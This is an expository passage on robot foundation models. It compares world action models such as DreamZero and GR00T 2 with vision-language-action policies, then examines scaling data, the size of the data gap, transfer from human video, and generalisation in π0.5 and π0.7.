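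A WAM needs no search, because each run produces a movement and its expected result as a pair. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) defines DreamZero as a function from the robot's history and a command to a probability distribution over such pairs. Ye and colleagues split that distribution into two factors:

p(*V*, *A* | *h*) = p(*V* | *h*) × p(*A* | *V*, *h*)

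Here *V* is the future video, *A* is the action chunk, and *h* is the model's input, which consists of past images, the command and the joint angles. The first factor is ordinary video prediction. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the movements that would produce the video. If the video shows the gripper moving five centimetres to the left and closing, the joint movements follow largely from the geometry of the arm. The equation holds for any two uncertain quantities, so it isn't evidence about robots, but it shows why starting from a good video generator helps. The generator already supplies most of the first factor, so the developer can use the robot data to train the model on the second.

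### Generating video and movements together

Some earlier systems used one network to generate the video and another to extract the movements. DreamZero does both with a single network, which Ye and colleagues built from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. An encoder first compresses the video frames into shorter lists of numbers. Like π0, the network uses flow matching, but it turns noise into compressed video as well as movements. Both have the same noise level at every step, so the network refines them together. If the half-finished video begins to show the gripper passing to the left of a bottle, the movements can shift left at the same step.

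On the two-armed robot that Ye and colleagues used most, each chunk covers 1.6 seconds and contains 48 movements, at 30 a second, and eight video frames, at five a second. The robot carries out one chunk while the computer works on the next. A video generator that builds on its own output drifts further from reality over time. To correct this drift, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images after the robot carries out each chunk. The model's visual memory covers only 6.6 seconds, so it has no record of which cupboard a lid came from a minute earlier.

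### Why video might teach physics

One argument for training robot models to predict video is that action labels leave out the objects the robot handles. Each of π0's actions is 18 numbers that describe only the robot. Suppose an operator makes the same lifting movement in two recordings, but the cup slips in one of them. Until the operator reacts, a VLA has the same training target in both. A model that must also predict the video has a different target as soon as the cup starts to slip, so its training includes what a slip looks like and what comes before one.

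Pretraining adds to this advantage. A VLA's vision-language model learned mostly from still images with captions, whereas a video generator learned from footage in which things fall, fold and pour. Even without action labels such as joint angles, video can train the first factor in the equation.

The argument has two weak points. A generator can make a convincing video of something impossible, because it is trained to match real footage without a separate check on the physics. And predicted video, like any video, doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. The second factor also still needs robot data, and Ye and colleagues expect robots with more degrees of freedom to need more of it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether video prediction helps in practice.

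### DreamZero's results

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms. They collected the data in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, and preferred variety to repetition. For comparison, they trained two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. One version of each had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots.

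The tests took place in a different part of the world from the training, with unfamiliar objects, and each model had 80 trials on each set of tasks. On ten tasks from the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2 percent and the best VLA 27.4 percent. On ten zero-shot tasks, which were not in the training data and included ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5 and 16.3 percent.

The scores measure task progress, so they include credit for unfinished work. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs often reached for an object regardless of the instruction and earned some of their points that way. They also reported success rates for a second robot, a single Franka arm, on which each model attempted 20 new tasks twice. DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts (22.5 percent), GR00T N1.6 five (12.5 percent) and π0.5 three (7.5 percent). Chance could easily produce DreamZero's four-attempt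 lead over GR00T N1.6.

To test whether size explained the difference, Ye and colleagues built VLAs about as large as DreamZero, with no earlier robot training, and tried them on easy pick-and-place tasks. The VLAs scored zero and often hovered beside the object without touching it, while DreamZero scored 50 percent. A 5-billion-parameter DreamZero scored only 21 percent because it more often generated video of impossible events. The VLAs' score reflects the training set as well as the type of model. DreamZero's score fell from 50 to 33 percent when repetitive recordings replaced the varied ones. VLAs have usually learned from repetitive recordings, but Ye and colleagues do not report how the VLAs in this test would score if trained on them.

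The gap also narrowed when the developers fine-tuned the models on a single job. With 33 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations or 40 hours of table-clearing, the best VLA did about as well as DreamZero. DreamZero kept a clear lead only at packing fruit. Its advantage therefore seems largest where the robot has the fewest demonstrations to copy.

Ye and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether a WAM can learn from watching people. They added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, without action labels, and average progress rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. They call this an early signal, but the gain could be luck. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the standard error of the 16-point difference is about 13.

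Most of DreamZero's failures came from its video predictions. When the predicted video showed a bad plan, the arm carried it out accurately. The developers conclude that better video generators would directly produce better robots.

### Cosmos 3

Nvidia built Cosmos 3, a more general family of models, partly to supply such generators. Its training data included about 767 million images, 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million action samples from robots, driving, moving cameras and first-person recordings of people, according to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*. Further training on recordings from a Franka robot arm turned Cosmos 3 into a robot policy that outputs movements and a video predicting their results.

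Nvidia trained two such policies with the same method, robot data and computing power. One started from the basic version of the model, and the other from a version that had also learned from the action samples. On RoboLab, a set of test tasks for robot arms, the first succeeded 28.1 percent of the time and the second 36.8 percent. This shows that training on actions from other settings, including driving, can improve a robot arm's performance. Nvidia presents the result as clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture, but both policies are WAMs, so the test cannot show that WAMs are a better design than VLAs.

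### Which parts of the design matter

Comparisons between whole systems do not show which ingredient made the difference. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one ingredient at a time. They worked mainly with two simulated test sets. RoboCasa-GR1 has 24 tabletop tasks under conditions like those in training. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions by moving the camera or objects, altering the light, rewording the command or adding sensor noise.

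They first compared models that could use the predicted video when generating movements with models that could not. On LIBERO-Plus, access to the video raised the success rate by about 15 points in one pair of models and 16 in another. On RoboCasa-GR1, it lowered the rate by 2 to 4 points. This fits DreamZero's results, where the advantage shrank on tasks with plenty of demonstrations.

Tang and colleagues then altered the predictions while the policies ran. Mixing noise into the predicted video changed the movements by less than 1 percent and barely affected success. Swapping the order of the two predicted segments cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. The policies evidently depend on the order of events in the prediction and hardly at all on its fine detail. These results are still compatible with the finding that DreamZero carries out whatever its video shows, mistakes included,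 if the noise blurs the picture without changing the plan. A blurred video of a hand reaching left still shows a hand reaching left. But a policy that ignores fine detail is probably not using a precise forecast of how a cup will tip, which weakens the more ambitious claims about learned physics.

The training objective mattered less than access to the video. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations, as a VLA is, succeeded in 78.0 percent of LIBERO-Plus trials, and adding video prediction raised this to 81.2 percent. Adding inverse dynamics as a separate objective made the policy slightly worse. Training on every objective from the start also did worse than using only imitation and video prediction. Adding the extra objectives only in the last fifth of training gave the best result, 83.2 percent. On RoboCasa-GR1, plain imitation beat all the combinations.

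Similarly, image encoders that merge several frames into one summary did better under familiar conditions, while those that process each frame separately did better under changed ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the merged summaries contain fixed timing patterns, which mislead the policy when the timing changes.

These experiments were moderate in scale, and larger models might behave differently. For real-robot data, Tang and colleagues compared predicted movements with recorded ones, again without running a robot. Video prediction raised the share of close matches from 49.9 to 51.8 percent, but a difference of that size gives little idea of how often a gripper would close on the cup.

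### Robustness against delay

There is evidence that predicting video helps when conditions differ from training, but findings conflict on which differences it helps with. This evidence supports less than the slogan Nvidia uses to sum up a talk by Jim Fan, "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models." According to Tang and colleagues' summary, *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026) found WAMs generally more robust to noise, lighting and layout changes, but still vulnerable to geometric changes. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, video prediction added 13 points when the camera had moved, a geometric change, but nothing when the layout had changed. The earlier study compared complete systems that differ in many ways, while Tang and colleagues compared small variations on one system, so neither result disproves the other.

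Geometric changes are hard to avoid outside a laboratory. Kitchen counters vary in height, and someone will eventually bump the camera. These changes give a WAM an extra way to fail, because it could predict a plausible video from the new angle but still translate it into a grip that lands a few centimetres off.

WAMs also take longer to compute. In its simplest form, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one chip to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to about 0.15 seconds by splitting the work between two data-centre chips, using less precise arithmetic and cutting the number of flow-matching steps from 16 to one. Going from four steps to one lowered the score for clearing a table from 83 to 52 percent, because the movements then depended on video that was still mostly noise. Training the model on pairs of noisy video and cleaner movements raised the one-step score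 to 74 percent. π0, by comparison, needs 0.073 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Smaller WAMs are catching up. The 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy runs on a computer small enough to fit in a robot and controls an arm at 15 movements a second. But it generates 32 movements at a time, so a robot that carried out all of them would go about two seconds without responding to a new image. The extra robustness may be worth that delay for sorting a cluttered shelf in an unfamiliar house, but it is not for catching a sliding glass.

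### GR00T 2

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that attention there had shifted from walking to handling objects. All the results below come from Nvidia. GR00T 2 generates future images and movements together, as DreamZero does. All robots share most of the network, and small added modules convert its plan into motor commands for a particular arm, hand or humanoid.

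The training data included 402,730 hours of video from people wearing head cameras at work, 10,184 hours from people using handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours from teleoperated robots, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Head-camera video is about 92 percent of the total and teleoperation about 5 percent. Whether such video can make up for the shortage of robot data depends on how much of it transfers to a robot's hands.

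Nvidia tested that on 72 tasks with Dexter, a robot with two multi-fingered hands. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that as Nvidia went from using none of the human video to all of it, the success rate rose from 64 to 77 percent in a video simulation and from 50 to 70 percent on the physical robot. This is stronger evidence than DreamZero's 12 minutes of video, because the test covered many more tasks and measured how often the robot completed them. In a separate test, Nvidia trained the model on video from cameras on the heads and wrists of people carrying out four laboratory procedures. Dexter then succeeded at all four without any teleoperated demonstrations.

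In the best-known result, GR00T 2 attempted 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. With no demonstrations on that robot, it completed 40 of the tasks at least once and succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on average. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71 percent, and five raised it to 95 percent. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of recording, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. π0 had needed at least five hours of demonstrations for even its simplest tasks.

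The choice of tasks makes these averages hard to interpret. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia picked the 50 from tasks on which the model had already exceeded 80 percent after five demonstrations, so a high average after five demonstrations was almost guaranteed. The effect across all the tasks Nvidia tried could be smaller, depending on how many it excluded. For example, if the model averaged 95 percent on the 50 selected tasks and 40 percent on another 50 that were excluded, its average over all 100 would be 67.5 percent rather than 95.

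Selection also distorts the other two figures. Tasks that a robot can learn from five demonstrations are probably easier than most to do with none, so 40 percent is likely to be too high for new tasks in general. Excluding every task that stayed difficult also exaggerates how much each extra demonstration helps. The result does show that GR00T 2 can learn at least 50 tasks from a few minutes of data, but not how likely a new household chore is to be one of them.

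For longer jobs, Nvidia paired GR00T 2 with a reasoning model as its planner. Starting from scattered parts, the combined system assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a toy car in 98, 97 and 97 out of 100 attempts. GR00T 2 without the reasoning model succeeded in 71 to 84 attempts, and a policy with only preliminary fine-tuning succeeded in 23 to 69. The combined system also plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts, and five chargers into sockets in all 20. Ye and colleagues had listed such precise insertions among DreamZero's weaknesses.

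The reasoning model can also mark on the camera image where to grip an object and where to put it. On short pick-and-place tasks, these marks raised the success rate from 40 to 92 percent on one type of arm and from 30 to 70 percent on Dexter. Many of the original failures therefore came from choosing the wrong object or place, and the arm could make the movement once it had the right target.

A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on a computer inside a humanoid and makes each prediction in 124 milliseconds. The humanoid served popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93 percent, but succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a spill with a towel under its foot.

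Nvidia's researchers acknowledge other limits, according to Infobae, which cites a report by The Decoder. GR00T 2 has no direct input from touch sensors, and it sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw that is only half turned. The two problems may be related, since a half-turned screw can look much like a tight one and a person would check it by feel. The reasoning model is also slow. When the robot sorted rubbish, it waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. At one decision per item, sorting 100 items would involve nearly twelve minutes of waiting.

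## Whether enough training data can be gathered

By training GR00T 2 on about 436,000 hours of recordings, mostly video of people at work, Nvidia made a bet that many robot developers share. They expect robots to improve as language models did, through more data and larger models. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A policy's performance rises predictably with the amount of training data.
2. Developers can collect enough data.
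3. The data contain the information that the task requires.
4. The gains continue up to the reliability that paid work demands.

If any of these is false, more data alone will not give robots the physical abilities of people. Robotics has no existing collection of data comparable to the text on the internet, so developers have to produce most of their data themselves, and they disagree about how much they need.

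### Measured scaling curves

The robotics company Generalist AI claims to have found a predictable relationship between data and performance. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model that learned from 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained copies of the model on subsets of different sizes and fine-tuned each copy on 16 sets of tasks. It then measured how far the model's predicted next action was from the recorded one, using recordings held back from training. The error followed a power law:

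*L*(*D*) = (*c* / *D*)^α

*L* is the prediction error and *D* is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data. Generalist fits the constants *c* and α to each set of tasks. Progress under a power law is predictable but can be slow. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21 percent, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

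The model also has to be large enough. A version with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early in training, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Low prediction error does not guarantee success, because a policy can be accurate on average and still fail in the fraction of a second when a plug meets its socket. Generalist therefore also ran blind comparisons on physical robots, and more pretraining raised the success rate. But the power law describes only prediction error, and Generalist has not published one for task success. The highest success rates also required more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves, in addition to the full pretraining.

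Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports that a later model's prediction error was still falling after eight months of continuous pretraining. This curve is longer than the earlier model's, but it is weaker evidence about data. Generalist also changed the architecture and algorithms during those months, so the curve combines the effects of data and better design.

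University researchers ran a more controlled test in *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). For both a VLA and a WAM, they kept the robot data fixed and added between 1 and 100 percent of about 1,850 hours of first-person video of people. On recordings from a physical two-armed robot, using all of the video instead of 1 percent cut the error in predicted wrist position by 20.2 percent for the VLA and 18.8 percent for the WAM. For a simulated robot, the reductions were 14.6 and 9.6 percent.

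After further training on the simulated tasks, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent and the WAM's from 39.6 to 45.4 percent. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the standard error of each difference is about 4.5 points, and either gain could be due to chance. Both models improved as their prediction errors fell, which makes a small real effect more likely.

These results support the premise that performance rises with data, but the gains are small. Using a hundred times as much video reduced the error by a fifth. If the VLA's trend continued, halving the original error would take roughly 1.7 million hours of video, far more than Yuan and colleagues tested.

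Counting hours may also be the wrong way to predict performance. When Yuan and colleagues used a single public video collection in place of a similar amount of mixed video, the error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They caution that the two conditions also differed in robot data, which accounts for some of the gap. Generalist also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume. If a model learns more from an hour in a new kitchen than from another hour in a familiar one, a developer who doubles the hours by repeating the same recordings will get less improvement than the curve predicts.

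### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial for *Science Robotics*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train today's large vision-language models. He converts the word and image tokens into time at commonly accepted rates, citing a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of, with video and motor commands together, came to about one year.

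At 8,760 hours a year, 100,000 years is 876 million hours, or about 2,000 times the data used to train GR00T 2. Only 23,500 of GR00T 2's hours came from teleoperated robots, the kind of data Goldberg was counting, and 876 million hours is about 37,000 times that amount.

Goldberg also writes that if the field collects a year of data each year, a general-purpose robot will arrive in 100,000 years. This is the weakest step in his argument, because data collection has become much faster. In November 2025 Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, a pace that would produce 100,000 years of data (876 million hours) in about 1,700 years. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs through an app called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, collecting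 876 million hours would take about 56 years.

The faster rates are for a different kind of data, however. Index collects video of people, which contains no motor commands for any robot.

### Six sources of data

| Source | What it records | Scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | images, joint angles and the operator's commands | 23,500 hours for GR00T 2 | a robot and a skilled operator for every hour |
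| Handheld or wearable grippers | images and the gripper's movements | over 500,000 hours at Generalist | the devices and the wearers' time |
| Sensor gloves and hand trackers | finger positions, and pressure if the glove has touch sensors | mostly research projects | equipment that can hinder normal work |
| First-person video | images, from which software estimates hand positions | 402,730 hours for GR00T 2 | payments, filtering and labelling |
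| Simulation | exact positions and calculated forces | as much as the computers can run | building scenes with accurate physics |
| Robots' own work and practice | images, joint angles, commands and results | about 193,000 hours at Ambi Robotics | robots good enough to use, and people to rescue them |

Teleoperation produces the data that most directly matches the robot, since every recorded command is one the robot can carry out. It is slow and expensive because a person has to operate the robot for every recording. Operators also see a delayed picture and can't feel what the robot touches, so they move more slowly and less fluidly than they would with their own hands.

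Generalist gathers data at this stage without using robots. It gives people "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements along with images. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours of this data. Generalist argues that people wearing the devices work at natural speed, which gives the model examples of fast movement that teleoperation rarely provides. But Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that handheld grippers and devices worn on the hands hinder the people using them and make ordinary work difficult.

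A head camera interferes least with the wearer, and Figure's payments for Index recordings give a rough idea of the price. About four months after launching the app, Figure says it has paid contributors $15 million. If the upload rate has never been higher than it is now, they have uploaded at most about 5.3 million hours, for an average payment of at least $2.80 per hour. At that price, 876 million hours would cost about $2.5 billion, not including processing.

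Much of the video would be unusable, though. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and kept about a tenth. If Figure also kept a tenth, collecting the same amount of usable video would cost around $25 billion and take more than 500 years at the present rate. Figure says it is "on a path to 100x" but doesn't specify what will grow. It plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next twelve months. If uploads grew to a hundred times their present rate, a year of them would come to about 1.6 billion hours. A billion dollars would cover only 63 cents an hour, even if none of it went on computing.

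Once a simulation works, collecting training data from it takes almost no work. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies and then ran it on physical robots without further training. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and flying, but calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

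He is equally doubtful about existing web video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of his target, and most of it has nothing to do with manual work. He also does not expect anyone in the foreseeable future to solve the problem of recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. First-person recordings make finger movements easier to recover, because developers can choose the camera, ask people to keep their hands in view and add cameras at the wrists.

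### Engineering as a way to collect data

The remaining source of data is robots at work, and Goldberg's proposal for closing the gap depends on it. General-purpose robots would produce the right data, but they do not exist yet. He suggests starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the setting hardly changes, such as sorting parcels. Developers would combine learned models with hand-engineered control, which he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers can test, repair or replace each module of the hand-engineered control separately, which helps make a robot reliable enough for customers to use. The robot would then earn money while recording data, which developers would use to improve the robot and teach it related skills.

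His main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years of data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in when needed. He also cites Waymo's driverless taxis, which get help from remote staff in unfamiliar situations.

Ambi's experience supports the claim that working robots can collect data in bulk. Its 22 years of data amount to about eight times the teleoperation data behind GR00T 2. But that data comes from handling parcels, and Ambi's step from sorting parcels to stacking them is small compared with the change needed to make dinner. Goldberg doesn't estimate how many such steps lie between warehouse work and kitchen work, or how likely customers are to pay for a robot at each one.

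He expects models that learn everything from data to surpass engineered systems eventually and general-purpose robots to become common. He disagrees with the optimists about when this will happen. The Robot Report names Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and Nvidia, among those who expect humanoids to do surgery, factory work or household service within a few years.

### How much data a robot needs

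The 100,000-year figure measures how much data language models had, and nobody has shown that robots need the same amount. Much of the text on the internet is about law, history or celebrities, which doesn't help a robot load a dishwasher. A robot can also get much of its general knowledge from a vision-language model, so its own training data can be mainly about movement.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) tested how far other data can stand in for robot data. Co-training means training a policy on data from its own robot together with other kinds of data. The researchers had 523 hours of data from their own robots and simulator, 1,150 hours from other robots, 2,271 hours of human video and 50 million image-and-text examples. They compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 physical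 trials, with statistical tests for each comparison.

Lin and colleagues found that image-and-text data, written descriptions of the recordings, and data from other robots all helped the policies cope with changed lighting, new tasks and unfamiliar instructions. The gains added up when the team combined the three kinds of data. The final model succeeded in 72.6 percent of simulated trials on tasks absent from its training, which the team reported as 36.4 percent better than a policy trained only on the team's own robot data.

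The extra data also helped with precise movement. Policies trained without it often failed to line up a cap with a bottle or grip a spatula properly. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations per task, the final model completed an average of 90.2 percent of the work in three long tasks, including packing a bag and preparing soup. A few thousand hours of varied data can therefore improve a robot a good deal, even when most of it comes from elsewhere.

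Human learning is another reason to doubt the 100,000-year target. An eighteen-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, fewer than the hours of data used to train GR00T 2. The hours are not equivalent, because the teenager spent them in one body, with a sense of touch, and could choose what to try next. As Moravec pointed out, evolution had also prepared the brain for physical action. Still, the comparison suggests that the kind of data and the way a learner uses it may matter more than a further thousandfold increase in quantity.

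Generalist's newer models can learn new tasks from little data, after first training on an enormous collection of recordings. GEN-1 learned each of its demonstration tasks from about one hour of robot data. GEN-1.5 can take a single example lasting 3 to 12 seconds as a prompt, and it succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten short tasks without further training. Brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 percent.

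Robots might also need more than 876 million hours, because an hour of movement data may provide less new information for training than an hour of text. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, and those words rarely form the same sentence twice, whereas an hour of shirt folding repeats nearly the same movements dozens of times.

### What robots learn from human recordings

Even unlimited video would not help with what the video leaves out. Kareer and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, treated the human body as another kind of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software estimated their hand positions. The team then fine-tuned the company's π0.5 model on a mixture of human video and robot data from related tasks. Only the human video contained the new home, objects or rule on which the robot would be tested.

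With three to five hours of human video for each task, success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32 to 71 percent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 percent. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53 to 63 percent. In another test, the robot data included placing eggs in cartons but not sorting them by colour. The robot sorted the eggs with 57 percent accuracy without the human video and 78 percent with it.

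This worked only when the model had already trained on varied robot data. Human video gave no benefit with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the available variety. For the dresser, gains appeared only with more than half of that variety. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot scenes were separate at first but overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. This evidence suggests that human video can extend a large robot dataset but not replace it.

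The value of human video also depended on the task. For the eggs and the dresser, it was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. When clearing the table, the policy scored 25 percent with human data alone and 65 percent with data from the robot. Human data helped about as much on that task as recordings from a different model of robot arm. The team also did not try to estimate from the video how far a gripper should open or close, because that is hard to judge from a human hand, so the policy learned this from robot data alone.

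Yuan and colleagues found a similar limit when they scored the parts of a movement separately. More human video steadily improved predictions of where the wrist should go, but did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or where the fingertips should be. They suggest that errors in estimating hand positions from video obscure such small movements. Human and robot hands may also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a more basic objection, that video leaves out touch.

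This pattern helps explain Figure's main claim about human video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to film people in buildings owned by the investment company Brookfield, which has more than 100,000 homes. Figure reports that a humanoid trained only on such video could respond to "go to the fridge" by walking there through a cluttered room. The policy had to output only a direction and a speed, which a moving head camera captures well. Figure gives no success rate, and the result is little evidence that the robot could open the fridge or take out an egg.

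Lin and colleagues tried two ways of using human video. In one, a network learned its own codes for the changes between frames, and the policy trained on these codes as if they were actions. This helped when robot data were scarce, but the benefit faded as robot data increased. In the other, a vision-language model wrote descriptions of the video, and these helped the policy with new tasks and unfamiliar objects. The policy evidently benefited from the video's information about objects and goals, which a sentence can convey, though the team did not test detailed hand tracking.

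The strongest contrary evidence comes from companies. Generalist states that it pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, which seems to conflict with Kareer and colleagues' result. The devices used to collect the data may explain the difference. Someone wearing pincers handles objects much as a robot gripper does, and the device measures its own movement, so software doesn't have to guess how far the hand is open. Nvidia's results with GR00T 2 are harder to explain this way, because Dexter learned its four laboratory procedures from video of people, so some finger skills do transfer from people to robots. Yuan and colleagues had far less video, and the benefit for fingers may appear only with much more.

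### From more data to reliable work

GEN-1 is Generalist's main evidence that scaling can make robots reliable enough for commercial use. The company reports average success rates of 19 percent for a model without pretraining, 64 percent for GEN-0 and 99 percent for GEN-1. These match the averages for the only three tasks on which it reports results for all three models: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the trials itself, and it acknowledges that other tasks it attempted did not reach 99 percent.

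More data alone probably does not explain the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because the failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent while the dataset roughly doubled. Generalist also credits reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of running the model. GEN-1 is therefore evidence that a developer can reach high reliability on selected tasks by starting from a large pretrained model, but not that more pretraining data would produce the same reliability on the next task.

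The co-training study by Lin and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that more data will make robots more dependable at tasks they already know. Variety in the data helped the robot cope with new things, but none of the added data produced a statistically significant change on tasks it had already practised under familiar conditions.

Raising a robot's success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent means eliminating nine in ten of its remaining failures. If the failure rate fell with more data according to a power law with an exponent α of 0.5, that would take 100 times as much data. If α were 0.1, it would take ten billion times as much, which no collection programme could supply. Generalist's published curve and those of Yuan and colleagues don't show which value is closer, because they measure errors in predicted movement rather than failed tasks.

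Recordings of people may be the wrong data for this stage, since people seldom make the mistakes a robot makes. A robot that practises a task records the mistakes and near misses that its own policy causes. Physical Intelligence took this approach with π*0.6, released in November 2025. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI's next advance will come from systems that keep learning from the world they operate in, rather than from more human-made data (cited in Harvey, 2026, *Watch Once, Learn Fast*).

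## Generalisation to new places, tasks and robot bodies

Practice makes a robot better at a chore in the room where it practised, but a household robot would have to cope with rooms, objects and jobs that its developers never recorded. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post introducing the VLA of that name, calls this a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places.

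### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose a policy has learned to put one mug on one shelf with one robot. If it generalises to new objects, it can also shelve a mug whose shape was not in its training data. If it generalises to new places, it can shelve the mug in another house, where the shelf is higher and the light is different. A new task is one that nobody demonstrated, such as hanging the mug on a hook. A new robot body might have heavier arms, or only one, so repeating the joint movements from the training data would no longer get the mug onto the shelf.

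New objects and places mainly change what the cameras see, and web pretraining helped RT-2 handle such changes. New tasks and robot bodies often require different movements as well. Most tests change only one or two of these four factors.

Fast adaptation differs from generalisation in that the robot first gets a few demonstrations or some time to practise in the new situation, rather than succeeding without any data from it. GR00T 2's high success rate after five demonstrations is therefore a measure of adaptation. The difference matters to a customer because somebody has to steer the robot through those demonstrations.

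### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues argue in *π0.5*, the paper behind the post, that nobody can record enough robot data to cover every plausible kitchen. They collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in various real homes. They added recordings from stationary robots, laboratory data on related tasks, step-by-step instructions from human supervisors, and web images with captions, questions and object locations. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

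To make use of such different material, π0.5 works in two steps. It first writes a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces an action chunk for that instruction:

p(*s*, *A* | *o*, *c*) = p(*s* | *o*, *c*) × p(*A* | *o*, *s*)

Here *c* is the overall command, *o* is what the robot senses, *s* is the short instruction and *A* is the action chunk. The movements depend on the overall command only through *s*. A stationary arm that has never cleaned a kitchen can therefore supply useful recordings of picking up plates. Web data and the supervisors' instructions help with choosing the next step.

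Black and colleagues tested the model in homes that were not in the training data, giving it broad commands such as "clean the bedroom". The robot did jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, including putting dishes in the sink, wiping up spills, hanging up towels and making beds. The researchers knew of no earlier robot under end-to-end learned control that had done such long and dexterous work in entirely new homes.

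These tests changed the place and the objects, but the robot and the types of chore were familiar. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that earlier VLAs could not do new tasks and often needed fine-tuning to do well even on tasks in their training data.

### How π0.7 learns from mixed recordings

Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026. Like π0, it combines a vision-language model with an action expert. The main change is that the prompt now describes how to do the task as well as what to do.

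A robotics company accumulates many poor recordings. Some show slow or clumsy operators, some show failed attempts, and thousands show the uneven work of earlier models. A policy that imitates every recording learns a mix of good and bad habits, so developers usually throw the poor ones away. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each attempt with its length, to the nearest 500 time steps, and its quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. A third label marks any stretch in which the robot made a mistake. Training links each style of movement to its labels. When the robot is working, the software requests a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of about 85 percent of the recordings of that task.

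For dexterous tasks, the software can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each flow-matching step, the network predicts a direction with the labels and another without them, and the software combines the two:

direction used = *v*(with) + β × (*v*(with) − *v*(without))

Ai and colleagues set β between 1.3 and 2.2. If the network predicts 1.2 for one number in the chunk with the labels and 1.0 without them, a β of 1.7 gives 1.2 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 1.54. This shifts the movement further toward what distinguishes fast, clean attempts from average ones.

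Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them, with and without labels. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse. With labels, the robot kept improving as recordings were added, even though their average quality fell. Labelling therefore reduces part of the data shortage by making more of the existing recordings useful.

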